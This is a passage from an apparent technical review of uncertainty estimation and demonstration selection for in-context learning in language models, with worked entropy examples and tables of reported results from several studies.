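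The first term, the expected entropy, is the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew the task. It is the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, the mutual information between the label and the task, is how much knowing the task would reduce the entropy on average. It is never negative and is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty.

For example, suppose two tasks are equally likely:

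| | "Yes" under task A | "Yes" under task B | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks disagree | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Both tasks are coin flips | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The tasks disagree, after one more demonstration | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

In the last row, the new demonstration has an input on which the tasks disagree in the same way, and its label is "yes". Bayes' rule raises the weight of task A from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability of "yes" becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Only the mutual information falls. Mutual information measures how much knowing the task would help with a given input. It is zero in the second row, even though the task is completely unknown, because knowing the task would not change the prediction.

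The first two rows produce the same prediction, so no calculation on that prediction alone can distinguish them. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, make this point for coin flips and show that the difference appears in how the predictions change as more data arrive. Using those changes to distinguish the two cases requires a model whose predictions change as a Bayesian learner's would.

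### The martingale test

A Bayesian learner that treats the demonstrations as independent draws from one hidden task must make the same predictions whatever order they appear in. It weighs each task by the product of the probabilities that the task gives to the demonstrations, and a product does not depend on the order of its factors. De Finetti's theorem gives the converse: under mild conditions, a model that generates exchangeable data predicts as if it were inferring a hidden task. Prompted models whose answers change with the order of the demonstrations are therefore not Bayesian learners of this kind.

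Falck and colleagues test another consequence, the martingale property. It requires that data the model invents for itself should not change its predictions on average:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

Here Z₁ to Zₙ are the observed items, and k can be any positive whole number. In the example, the model first gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. An invented demonstration labelled "yes" would raise it to 0.82, and one labelled "no" would lower it to 0.18. The two labels are equally likely, so the average stays at 0.5. If a model instead moved to 0.9 after "yes" and 0.3 after "no", the average would be 0.6, and the model would have become more confident in "yes" without any new evidence.

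Failing the test could matter in practice. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to simulate the rest. The order of the patients has no medical meaning, but a model that fails the test could give different forecasts depending on which patient it simulates first.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave the models artificial data, had them generate many continuations, and checked whether statistics of the continuations fell within the 95% range of a reference Bayesian model.

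| Data | Observed and generated items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 and 25 | Most models passed; GPT-4 was the main exception |
| The same coin flips | 50 and 100 | Failures were more frequent |
| Numbers from a normal distribution | 100 and 50 | Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Short texts about a symptom and a disease | 80 and 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models shown, failed |

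They also estimated the coin's bias from each continuation and measured how widely the estimates varied. This spread measures epistemic uncertainty and should shrink with more observed flips. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few flips. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than the rest, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step will make at least one error in 22% of continuations of length 25 and in 63% of those of length 100. Falck and colleagues make the same general point and therefore rely mainly on short continuations. The failures on normally distributed numbers and on text are harder to explain by accumulated errors. The models tested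 date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse.

The test also rejects only Bayesian learners that treat demonstrations as independent once the task is known. The theory of Xie and colleagues does not require this independence, because in their artificial documents the end of one example affects the start of the next. Reordering four demonstrations changed the accuracy of one of their small transformers by 10 to 40%. But the usual entropy split does assume this independence, so a failed test still weakens the case for it. Later methods have kept the Bayesian formula as an approximation and differ in how they produce the predictions to average.

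### Varying the demonstrations

Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, run the model on the same test input with several sets of demonstrations. For each set, they generate ten outputs with beam search, which keeps the most likely continuations, and combine the outputs' probabilities into one distribution over the labels. They then split the entropy into the average entropy under a single set and the disagreement between sets. Wang, Sheng and colleagues later used the same split for many-shot prompts. Both groups call the average entropy epistemic and the disagreement aleatoric, the reverse of the standard names. Ling and colleagues reason that demonstrations are data, so variation between sets is uncertainty from the data, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the model's parameters and decoding settings.

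The standard names fit better in one respect. Giving the model more demonstrations can often reduce the disagreement between small sets, but the average entropy can remain positive however much the model knows. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* for related methods that vary clarifications of a question instead of demonstrations. In those methods, even a model with perfect knowledge has a positive average entropy if the outcome is random once the question is clear.

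Swapping the names back does not fully solve the problem, because the standard split averages over the tasks that are plausible given one fixed set of demonstrations, while Ling and colleagues average over different sets. Suppose every set leaves the same two tasks equally likely, one giving "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Each set then produces a prediction of 0.5, so the sets do not disagree and the average entropy is 1 bit. The standard split would attribute 0.53 of that 1 bit to ignorance of the task. Conversely, a model with a strong recency bias may give different answers for different sets even when every set makes the task clear.

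Their experiment with off-task demonstrations fits this analysis. LLaMA-2-13B sorted short texts into six emotions, using demonstrations from either the same dataset or an unrelated one about whether sentences are grammatical. The researchers tested whether uncertainty was higher with the unrelated demonstrations. Average entropy separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.607 for disagreement and 0.712 for semantic entropy, an earlier measure that groups generated answers by meaning. When the off-task demonstrations came from a financial sentiment dataset, the AUROC was 0.935 for average entropy, 0.682 for disagreement and 0.644 for semantic entropy.

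A model shown grammar demonstrations has little idea how to label emotions, so it lacks knowledge about the task. Yet average entropy, the aleatoric term in the standard split, rose most reliably. The model was probably uncertain in a similar way after each off-task prompt, so the uncertainty appeared within each prediction rather than as disagreement between predictions. Ling and colleagues did not compare average entropy with the sum of their two terms in this test, so the results don't show whether splitting the entropy helped.

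Average entropy was also usually better than disagreement at identifying wrong answers. Ling and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaMA 2 on five datasets with two ways of drawing demonstrations, and average entropy had the higher AUROC in 26 of the 30 combinations. For LLaMA-2-70B on film reviews, with at least one demonstration per label, its AUROC was 0.851, compared with 0.697 for disagreement. These results do not show which kind of uncertainty causes errors, since both noisy labels and an unclear task can raise average entropy.

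### Adding invented queries

Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, keep the demonstrations fixed and use the standard names. Their method estimates how much the model's entropy would fall if it received an additional labelled example:

1. Invent a query z, for example by slightly changing the test input or asking another language model to rephrase it.
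2. Record the probability that the model gives to each possible answer u to this query.
3. Add z to the prompt with each possible answer in turn, and predict the label of the real test input each time.
4. Average the entropies of these predictions, weighting each by the probability of its answer u.
5. Repeat with other queries and keep the lowest average.

The result is an upper bound on aleatoric uncertainty if the model is Bayesian in the required sense:

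Σ_u p(u | z, D) · H[p(y | x, D, z, u)] ≥ Σ_θ p(θ | D) · H[p(y | x, θ)]

The bound holds because an invented answer can at most fully reveal the task. Subtracting the estimate from the total entropy gives a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty. If the estimate exceeds the total entropy, Jayasekera and colleagues use the total instead, so the epistemic term cannot be negative.

In the earlier example of two tasks that disagree, suppose the invented query is the test input itself. Either answer lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.68 bits, so the method would estimate aleatoric uncertainty at 0.68 bits instead of the true 0.47, and epistemic uncertainty at 0.32 instead of 0.53. Two such queries would lower the aleatoric estimate to 0.59. Jayasekera and colleagues use only one query at a time to keep the search manageable. One well-chosen query can be enough, because if the two tasks give certain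 and opposite answers to it, the answer would reveal the task.

They respond to the objection of Falck and colleagues in two ways. First, they average the model's predictions over random orders of the context, as in permutation averaging, which makes its predictions depend less on the order. Second, they check the martingale property for each invented query by averaging the predictions over the query's possible answers. They discard the query if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this average and the original prediction is too large.

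Passing this check does not make a model Bayesian, as Jayasekera and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the true labels are coin flips, but the model tends to copy the label given in the prompt for the same input. Adding an invented "yes" moves the predicted probability of "yes" to 0.99, and adding an invented "no" moves it to 0.01. The average is still 0.5, so the query passes. But each prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the method would attribute almost all of the original one bit of uncertainty to lack of knowledge. In Jayasekera and colleagues' experiments, repeating the test input as the query gave the lowest aleatoric estimates. It also changed the average prediction more than a slightly altered input did, and they recommend the altered input.

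The method gave sensible results on artificial data, where the researchers knew the source of the noise. With 15 demonstrations of a simple two-class problem, Qwen2.5-14B's aleatoric uncertainty was highest near the boundary between the classes, and its epistemic uncertainty grew with distance from the demonstrations. Adding demonstrations reduced epistemic uncertainty but left aleatoric uncertainty fairly stable. An alternative method, which follows Falck and colleagues in generating long sequences of future data, was less reliable because its results varied greatly with the statistical model that the researchers fitted to the sequences.

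Jayasekera and colleagues then tested whether the split improves decisions. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Here there were five buttons, and the best one paid out with a probability 0.2 higher than the others. The player pressed the button with the highest value of

estimated reward + α × uncertainty

where α sets how strongly uncertainty encourages exploration. The uncertainty was either the total variance of the predicted reward or only its epistemic part. Regret is the average reward lost per press compared with always choosing the best button, and the worst-case figure averages the worst 30% of runs.

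| Midpoint of the payout probabilities | α | Total variance: mean and worst-case regret | Epistemic variance: mean and worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.100, 0.196 | 0.087, 0.147 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.100, 0.198 | 0.124, 0.152 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.035, 0.198 | 0.068, 0.149 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.158, 0.199 | 0.105, 0.140 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.076, 0.199 | 0.050, 0.092 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.151, 0.195 | 0.092, 0.135 |

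Epistemic variance gave lower worst-case regret in all six settings and lower mean regret in four, because an epistemic bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates. Total variance also includes the randomness of the rewards, which remains however often the player presses the buttons. In the last row's setting, the best button gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.6, so their variances are 0.16 and 0.24. With α = 5, total variance gives each inferior button a bonus 0.4 larger than the best button's, which outweighs its lower reward.

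The epistemic method did better than total variance, but in five of the six settings its worst-case regret was higher than that of UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that uses no language model. UCB1's worst-case regret ranged from 0.122 to 0.128. Mean regret also varied widely between runs.

The second test was to recognise questions that came from a different dataset than the 15 demonstrations. Jayasekera and colleagues used three sets of yes-or-no questions and tried every pairing. The table gives the AUROC for separating the unfamiliar questions from the familiar ones:

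| Demonstrations from | Unfamiliar questions from | Total uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general knowledge) | HotpotQA | 0.355 | 0.600 |
| BoolQ | PubMedQA | 0.570 | 0.395 |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | BoolQ | 0.712 | 0.780 |
| HotpotQA | PubMedQA | 0.754 | 0.775 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | BoolQ | 0.679 | 0.471 |
| PubMedQA | HotpotQA | 0.382 | 0.483 |

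The epistemic term did better in four of the six pairings, but only three of its scores were above chance. Total uncertainty mostly reflected which dataset the question came from. The model was more certain about HotpotQA questions whether they were familiar or not, which explains the low scores in the first and last rows. Subtracting the aleatoric estimate reduced this effect but did not remove it. The mixed results may also mean the datasets are not very different tasks for the model, since all three ask for a yes or no answer.

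With 20 invented queries, two possible answers and five orders of the context, the procedure takes 300 extra runs of the model for one test input. It also works only when the answer is a number or comes from a short list, because it has to calculate a prediction for each invented response.

### Injecting a task vector

Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, look for the inferred task inside the model. Their method builds on earlier findings that a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, carry a compact representation of the task. Adding this representation, called a function vector, to a model's internal state can make it perform the task without demonstrations. The method has four steps:

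1. Shuffle the labels of the demonstrations, then replace the output of one attention head with its average output on correctly labelled prompts. Repeat this for every head, and select the 20 heads whose replacement most increases the probability of the right label.
2. Run the model on the actual prompt and add up the outputs of these heads at the last token. The sum is the self-function vector.
3. Run the prompt again and add the vector to the internal state at the last token, about a third of the way through the network.
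4. Take the entropy of the new prediction as the aleatoric uncertainty, and subtract it from the original entropy to get the epistemic part.

Injecting the vector is meant to bring the prediction closer to what it would be if the task were known. But the standard formula averages entropy over all plausible tasks, and Chung and colleagues inject only one vector. If a prompt leaves a model uncertain between two tasks, a vector from that prompt may represent a mixture of both. Injecting the vector could also raise the entropy, which would make the epistemic estimate negative, even though mutual information cannot be negative.

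Chung and colleagues checked the shortcut by averaging over up to 50 vectors, each built from a random selection of the chosen heads. The average differed from the single-vector estimate by 0.024 on a mean of 1.302. The estimate is therefore stable, but all the vectors came from the same prompt, so the check does not show that they represent different plausible tasks. Chung and colleagues describe the link between function vectors and Bayesian inference as indirect.

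Since nobody knows the true split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for real text, Chung and colleagues changed the prompts in ways that should affect one kind of uncertainty. In their main test, they gave a model ten demonstrations and replaced 0%, 30%, 60%, 90% or 100% of the labels with wrong ones. They calculated the rank correlation between the share of wrong labels and their estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The next table compares their method with the entropy of the ordinary prediction.

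| Task | LLaMA-2-70B: entropy | LLaMA-2-70B: task vector | LLaMA-2-7B: entropy | LLaMA-2-7B: task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word categories ("Which of these is a dog?") | 0.734 | 0.798 | 0.177 | 0.167 |
| HellaSwag (how a description continues) | 0.491 | 0.566 | 0.061 | 0.064 |
| GSM8K (mathematics, as multiple choice) | 0.389 | 0.476 | 0.143 | −0.023 |
| AG News | 0.767 | 0.731 | 0.739 | 0.746 |
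| Emotions | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.242 | 0.238 |

The task vector had a higher correlation than plain entropy in four of the five tasks for the 70-billion-weight model, but in only two for the smallest. Across all five models, which also included LLaMA-2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, it did better in 16 of 25 comparisons. The difference was less than 0.02 in 14 of the 25, so plain entropy was often about as good.

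This is unsurprising, because wrong labels raise total entropy too. They make the task look noisier and also give the model less evidence about what the task is. A measure of total uncertainty can therefore closely follow the share of wrong labels without separating noise from lack of knowledge. In the same comparison, the method of Ling and colleagues has a correlation of 0.734 on word categories for the largest model. This is hard to interpret as a measure of label noise, because the term they call aleatoric measures disagreement between sets of demonstrations.

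In a second test, the researchers used questions with two correct options each and varied the share of demonstrations that were of this kind. The task vector's correlation with this share was 0.640 for LLaMA-2-7B and 0.292 for LLaMA-2-70B, compared with 0.514 and 0.208 for plain entropy. An ordinary function vector, averaged over many prompts, reached 0.633 and 0.257, so most of the improvement over plain entropy did not depend on building the vector from the prompt being tested.

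A third test changed the question instead of the demonstrations, by rephrasing it and inserting stray symbols. This should raise only epistemic uncertainty, so the best aleatoric measure is the one that changes least. The task vector's correlation with the amount of change was 0.026 for LLaMA-2-70B, compared with 0.081 for plain entropy. However, an estimate that never changed would do perfectly on this test, and plain entropy's low correlation suggests that the altered questions hardly affected the model's uncertainty. For Qwen2.5-7B, the task vector's correlation was 0.289, almost the same as plain entropy's 0.295.

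The expectation that unusual inputs raise only epistemic uncertainty comes from a preliminary experiment on artificial data, using the method of Jayasekera and colleagues. According to the main text, moving the test input away from the demonstrations raised the epistemic term in large models and left the aleatoric term mostly unchanged, but the appendix describes the opposite result for the same experiment. In smaller models, both terms changed under every alteration.

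The method can help identify wrong answers. For LLaMA-2-7B, its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.749, compared with 0.554 for plain entropy. On AG News and the emotions dataset, the two scores differed by no more than 0.002. For this test, Chung and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose the layer and the number of heads from 63 combinations. Finding the heads also takes labelled data and access to the model's internals, so a user with only eight labels and a commercial model could not apply the method.

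### Checking a split against known changes

The tests by Chung and colleagues depend on knowing in advance which term a change should affect. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, found that simple expectations about this can be wrong. They trained small transformers to infer a hidden arithmetic rule from examples and estimated a probability distribution over the models' weights. Random labels in the examples raised both the aleatoric and the epistemic term. More examples lowered the aleatoric term, although more data should not reduce true noise.

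Their choice of hidden variable helps explain the second result. They split the entropy over possible weights, so the epistemic term measures how much models with different weights disagree. If each model is unsure which arithmetic rule applies, that uncertainty raises the expected entropy and counts as aleatoric. More examples make the rule clearer and so lower the aleatoric term. A split over possible rules would count the same uncertainty as epistemic. Both calculations can be correct and still give different numbers, so a reported split is hard to interpret unless the researchers state what they averaged over.

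Vashurin and colleagues make this dependence explicit by splitting uncertainty into three terms. For a question such as "Who won the race?", which does not specify the race, the first term is the uncertainty that would disappear if the user clarified the question. The second is the randomness that would remain after clarification, and the third is uncertainty about the model's parameters. To test the split, they altered 1,000 questions so that information was missing and compared them with the originals. With the small model Gemma E2B, the clarification term identified the altered questions with an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.737 for total uncertainty and 0.537 for the remaining randomness. On a separate set of naturally ambiguous questions, the AUROC was 0.658 for the clarification term and 0.517 for total uncertainty.

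This is better evidence for separating the two kinds of uncertainty than a correlation with label noise would be, because the researchers knew which information was missing and total uncertainty did worse. A similar test for demonstrations would estimate epistemic uncertainty from a short prompt, add more labelled examples, and check whether predictions improved most where the estimate was highest. Jayasekera and colleagues came close to this on artificial data, where the epistemic term fell as they added demonstrations. That does not show whether the term predicts which real questions would benefit from more demonstrations.

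Even an accurate split over tasks would miss some errors. If a fixed model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.99 under every task it considers plausible, the total entropy is 0.08 bits and the mutual information is zero. Both terms are small despite the error because they are calculated from the model's own probabilities, without comparing them with the correct label.

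## Choosing demonstrations by similarity, coverage and uncertainty

Someone with only eight labelled examples can choose little more than their order. With a pool of hundreds or thousands of examples, a program can select different demonstrations for each test input. It can select them by their similarity to the input, by how much of the task they cover as a set, or by how uncertain the model is with them in the prompt. Nearly all studies of these rules measure accuracy and not calibration.

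### Nearest neighbours of the test input

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, proposed the rule that most later work uses as a baseline. A program computes an embedding e_x for the test input and e_d for each candidate, and fills the prompt with the k candidates that have the highest cosine similarity:

cos(e_x, e_d) = (e_x · e_d) / (|e_x| |e_d|)

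GPT-3 did much better with these neighbours than with random demonstrations, and a larger pool improved it further.

The rule still helps newer models, but not on every task. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B with eight demonstrations on eight tasks in *D.Va*. Using neighbours as demonstrations raised average accuracy from 64.9% to 72.3%. Accuracy doubled from 38.2% to 76.4% on TREC, which asks what type of answer a question calls for, but fell from 73.5% to 69.2% on CommonsenseQA.

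A likely reason for the difference is that neighbours often share the test input's label on TREC but not on CommonsenseQA, where each question has its own five options. *Self-Adaptive In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that accuracy rose with the share of demonstrations that had the test input's correct label. On TREC, a majority vote over the labels of eight neighbours, without any language model, was right 51.6% of the time, while GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) reached 40.8% with the same kind of neighbours in its prompt. On CommonsenseQA the vote scored 19.6%, about the same as guessing. Some of the benefit of retrieval on classification tasks may therefore come from copying labels.

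Choosing demonstrations by similarity also doesn't account for which model will be given the prompt. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Demonstration Selection Strategies in In-Context Learning*, gave several models the same three random selections of demonstrations. One selection worked better than another with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 but worse with the 13-billion-parameter version.

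### Covering more of the task

The nearest neighbours of an input may be nearly identical to each other, in which case the later ones add little. Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, choose demonstrations that cover different topics. Their method, TopicK, has four steps:

1. GPT-4o labels each example in the pool with its main topics.
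2. A small network learns to predict these topics from an example's embedding, so that it can also estimate the topics of a new test input.
3. The language model answers every example in the pool without demonstrations, which gives its accuracy on each topic.
4. The program picks demonstrations one at a time by the score below, plus a weighted cosine similarity. After each pick, it counts only topics that the next demonstration would newly cover.

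score(x, d) = Σₜ (need of x for topic t × coverage of t by d) / (model's accuracy on t)

One test question asked what to call organisms that mainly eat plants. The network rated the question's need for the topic "omnivore" at 0.90 and for "herbivore" at 0.87. The model's accuracy on the two topics was 0.85 and 0.75. Dividing need by accuracy gave weights of 1.06 and 1.16, so the program gave more weight to a demonstration about herbivores.

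Across six datasets and six open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, TopicK was on average 1.59% more accurate, in relative terms, than the strongest earlier methods. With Llama-3.2-1B on medical exam questions, accuracy was 39.8% with nearest neighbours and 41.8% with TopicK. Accuracy fell to 40.1% when TopicK did not discount topics it had already covered.

Kweon and colleagues present the score as a way of making the test input more predictable. Their derivation divides by the overall probability of each topic, but the method instead divides by the model's accuracy on that topic. Dividing by accuracy helps in practice, since leaving it out lowered accuracy on all three datasets they checked.

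Xin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UCS*, estimate coverage without naming topics. They group the pool into clusters using the language model's own embeddings, then apply the Good–Turing estimator, which biologists use to estimate how many species a sample has missed. If f₁ clusters appear once in a set of demonstrations, f₂ twice and so on, the simplest estimate of how many new clusters a second sample of the same size would reveal is

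U = f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄ + …

Suppose ten demonstrations contain six clusters once and two clusters twice. The set shows 8 clusters, U is 6 − 2 = 4, and the total is 12. Ten demonstrations that contain five clusters twice each show 5, and U is −5, which the method replaces with zero. It adds the total, with a weight, to the score of an existing selection rule. (The full version also shrinks the later terms of the series, which are noisy.)

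The estimator assumes a random sample, but a program chose the set for its high score, so the total is better read as a reward for variety than as a count of clusters. With ten demonstrations, the reward improved VoteK, a rule that picks one varied set for all test inputs, by up to 6.2% on datasets of user requests. Rules that already adapted to each input gained little. The largest reported gain, 12.5 percentage points, was five more correct answers on a reasoning task with 40 test questions.

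Selection matters less in long prompts. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash with up to 200 demonstrations. On a version of TREC with 50 labels, accuracy with similar demonstrations barely changed after the first 50, while accuracy with random ones kept rising. Prompts with 20 similar demonstrations and up to 180 fixed ones matched or beat the best single selection rule. They also needed much less computation, because the model can store its results for the fixed part and reuse them for every test input.

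### Minimising the model's uncertainty

Wu and colleagues start from an ideal rule, which is to choose the demonstrations c that give the true label y the highest probability. This is the same as minimising −log₂ p(y | c, x), the number of bits needed to encode the label. Nobody knows the true label at this stage, so they average over all possible labels and weight each by the model's own probability for it:

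−Σᵧ p(y | c, x) log₂ p(y | c, x) = H(y | c, x)

The rule is to pick the selection and order of demonstrations that minimise the entropy of the answer. In practice, the program retrieves 30 neighbours, draws ten random selections of eight in random order, and keeps the one with the lowest entropy.

Peng and colleagues instead choose the demonstrations that make the test input most predictable:

c* = argmin over c of H(x | c) = H(x, c) − H(c)

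Here H is the number of bits the model uses to encode a text. If one set of demonstrations takes 90 bits alone and 120 with the test input, the input adds 30 bits. If another set takes 115 and 140, the input adds only 25, so the program chooses the second set. The rule doesn't require a list of labels, so it also works for translation.

Both rules usually choose among the nearest neighbours, and most of the improvement over random demonstrations comes from that first step. The table shows average accuracy with eight demonstrations:

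| Selection rule | Llama 2 7B, seven tasks (Peng and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, eight tasks (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.2% | 64.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 72.3% |
| Lowest answer entropy | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| Most predictable input | 77.9% | 72.6% |

The two uncertainty rules rank differently across the studies, so neither is clearly better. Both are slow, because the language model must process every candidate prompt. Kweon and colleagues found that choosing demonstrations for predictable inputs took 37 times as long as TopicK on one dataset.

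Statistics of a model's internal activations predict at best weakly which demonstrations will improve accuracy. In *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026) scored about 1,000 candidate demonstrations per task by features such as mean and maximum activation, and compared the scores with accuracy in one-shot prompts. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.33 in absolute value.

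### When the lowest entropy gives the wrong answer

The weak step in the argument for low entropy is replacing the true label with the model's own probabilities. Suppose the test input is the negative review "I laughed all the way through this tragedy", and the program has two candidate demonstrations:

| Demonstration | Probability of "Positive" | Probability of "Negative" | Entropy (bits) | Bits to encode the true label |
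|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I laughed from start to finish." Positive | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 5.06 |
| "The death scene had everyone giggling." Negative | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.51 |

The ideal rule would choose the demonstration about the death scene, which leads to the right answer. The entropy rule chooses the other one, and the model is wrong with 97% confidence. Choosing the demonstration that makes the input most predictable could fail here too, because the other demonstration's opening words, "I laughed", make the similar opening of the test review easier to predict.

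The entropy rule also assumes that, among the prompts available for one input, those that make the model more confident are more likely to make it right. A good AUROC over a whole test set does not establish this, since it may come from recognising easy questions. Testing the assumption requires comparing different prompts for the same question.

Results from Wu and colleagues indirectly suggest that the premise holds more often than not for GPT2-XL. When the model chose among neighbours by lowest entropy, its average accuracy over eight tasks rose from 58.1% to 60.2%. Choosing by highest entropy, a rule they attribute to Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, lowered it to 51.4%.

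The preference for high entropy makes more sense when it applies to the labels predicted for many inputs together. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, show that most such rules are approximately parts of one quantity, the mutual information between inputs and answers:

(entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of the predictions)

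Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose one prompt gives "Positive" a probability of 0.99 for every review. Both entropies are 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is zero. Another prompt gives "Positive" a probability of 0.9 for half the reviews and 0.1 for the rest. The entropies are then 1 and 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Selecting for low entropy alone would favour the first prompt, even though its predictions don't depend on the review. Wu and colleagues note that mutual information is always zero for a single input, so a program that processes inputs one at a time cannot use it to detect this failure.

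Zhang, Xiao and colleagues bring a true label back into the calculation. Their program sets aside the nearest labelled neighbour of the test input and checks how well each candidate demonstration helps the model answer it. With x_v and y_v for the neighbour's text and label, and x for the test input, it selects the candidates with the lowest values of

(1 − λ) · [−log p(y_v | d, x_v)] + λ · [−log (p(x | d) / p(x_v | d))]

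The second term lowers the score if the demonstration makes the test input more predictable than the neighbour. With λ = 0.6, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 75.4% accuracy, compared with 74.5% under the lowest-entropy rule. The check can still mislead if the neighbour has a different label for a reason the model misses. In the example, "I laughed from start to finish" would be such a neighbour.

They also measured perplexity on the correct labels, which is low when the model gives those labels high probability. With Llama-3.2-1B, the two uncertainty rules gave higher accuracy than nearest neighbours but did not effectively lower this perplexity. One explanation is that the model became more confident in its remaining errors, as in the constructed case.

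### Choosing which examples to label

The rules so far assume that the pool already has labels. When people must pay for labels, the usual advice is to annotate the examples on which the model is most uncertain. This is compatible with the low-entropy rule, which applies to the model's prediction for the test input once the demonstrations are in the prompt, not to its predictions for the examples being annotated. In the earlier example of two tasks that disagree, an input whose label had 1 bit of entropy was worth labelling because the label lowered the uncertainty about a similar input to 0.68 bits.

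High uncertainty alone does not make an example useful, because its label may be pure noise, which would teach the model nothing. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Margatina et al., 2023) compared selection rules on 15 GPT and OPT models and 24 tasks. Choosing examples similar to the test input did best. Choosing uncertain examples did poorly, although it works well in ordinary supervised learning, and noisy labels may be part of the reason.

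For models that hide their probabilities, Krasheninnikov, Afolabi and colleagues, in *Beyond Grey-Box Assumptions*, a study mainly from Amazon Web Services, measure uncertainty by the disagreement between sampled answers. The model labels each example five times without demonstrations, and its uncertainty is

(number of different answers − 1) / (5 − 1)

The program then sends 20 examples for annotation and, for each test input, puts the five most similar ones in the prompt. With two possible labels, the formula can only give 0 or 0.25. A 4–1 split scores the same as a 3–2 split, so many examples tie.

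The researchers tested seven models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. When the probabilities were hidden, labelling the most uncertain examples gave an average accuracy of 68.71%, compared with 68.16% for labelling random ones. It did better than random on three of the six tasks and worse on the other three, so there is little evidence that it helps.

When the probabilities were visible, the best method was Cover-ICL, which chooses examples whose neighbourhoods together contain as many uncertain examples as possible. Its accuracy was 62.34%, compared with 59.75% for random choice. Without one model, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, the advantage falls from 2.6 to 1.1 points. The procedure also needed far more than 20 labels, because it estimated the uncertainty of each unlabelled example using a prompt with a different random set of five labelled examples. The settings with visible and hidden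 probabilities used different model versions and prompts, so their accuracies do not show whether hiding the probabilities matters.

### Searching for a set that works

Instead of relying on similarity or entropy, a program can try sets of demonstrations on labelled questions and keep those that work. The number of possible sets is enormous, so Purohit, V and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, treat the search as a bandit problem in which each set is a button and its accuracy is the reward. Their method, CASE, predicts the accuracy of a set by adding up a contribution from each demonstration:

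predicted accuracy = Σᵢ αᵢ × (average similarity of demonstration i to the validation questions)

CASE keeps a list of the ten most promising sets and five challengers. In each round, it picks a set whose accuracy would help determine which of them belong in the top ten, tests it on 20 validation questions, and updates the weights αᵢ. It then replaces weak challengers with new random sets that have higher predicted accuracy.

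On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, CASE needed 480 calls to the language model, compared with 3,619 for EXPLORA, an earlier search method. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy was 79.9% with CASE and 77.9% with EXPLORA, although CASE had selected the demonstrations using the smaller Mistral-7B. On StrategyQA, accuracy was higher with EXPLORA (85.7%) than with CASE (84.5%).

The formula adds up separate contributions, so two near-duplicates both receive full credit and interactions between demonstrations are not represented. A score from twenty questions is also noisy. If a set's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Testing each set once and keeping the best gave 76.7% on GSM8K, which suggests that sharing information between sets helps.

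DiSP, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, predicts whether a given set will work for a given query:

1. Run the language model on each training query with many random sets, each containing one demonstration per label, and record how often the answer is right.
2. Train a small text classifier to predict from the query alone which of four difficulty levels it belongs to.
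3. For every level except the hardest, train a judge to predict whether a particular set will lead to the right answer.
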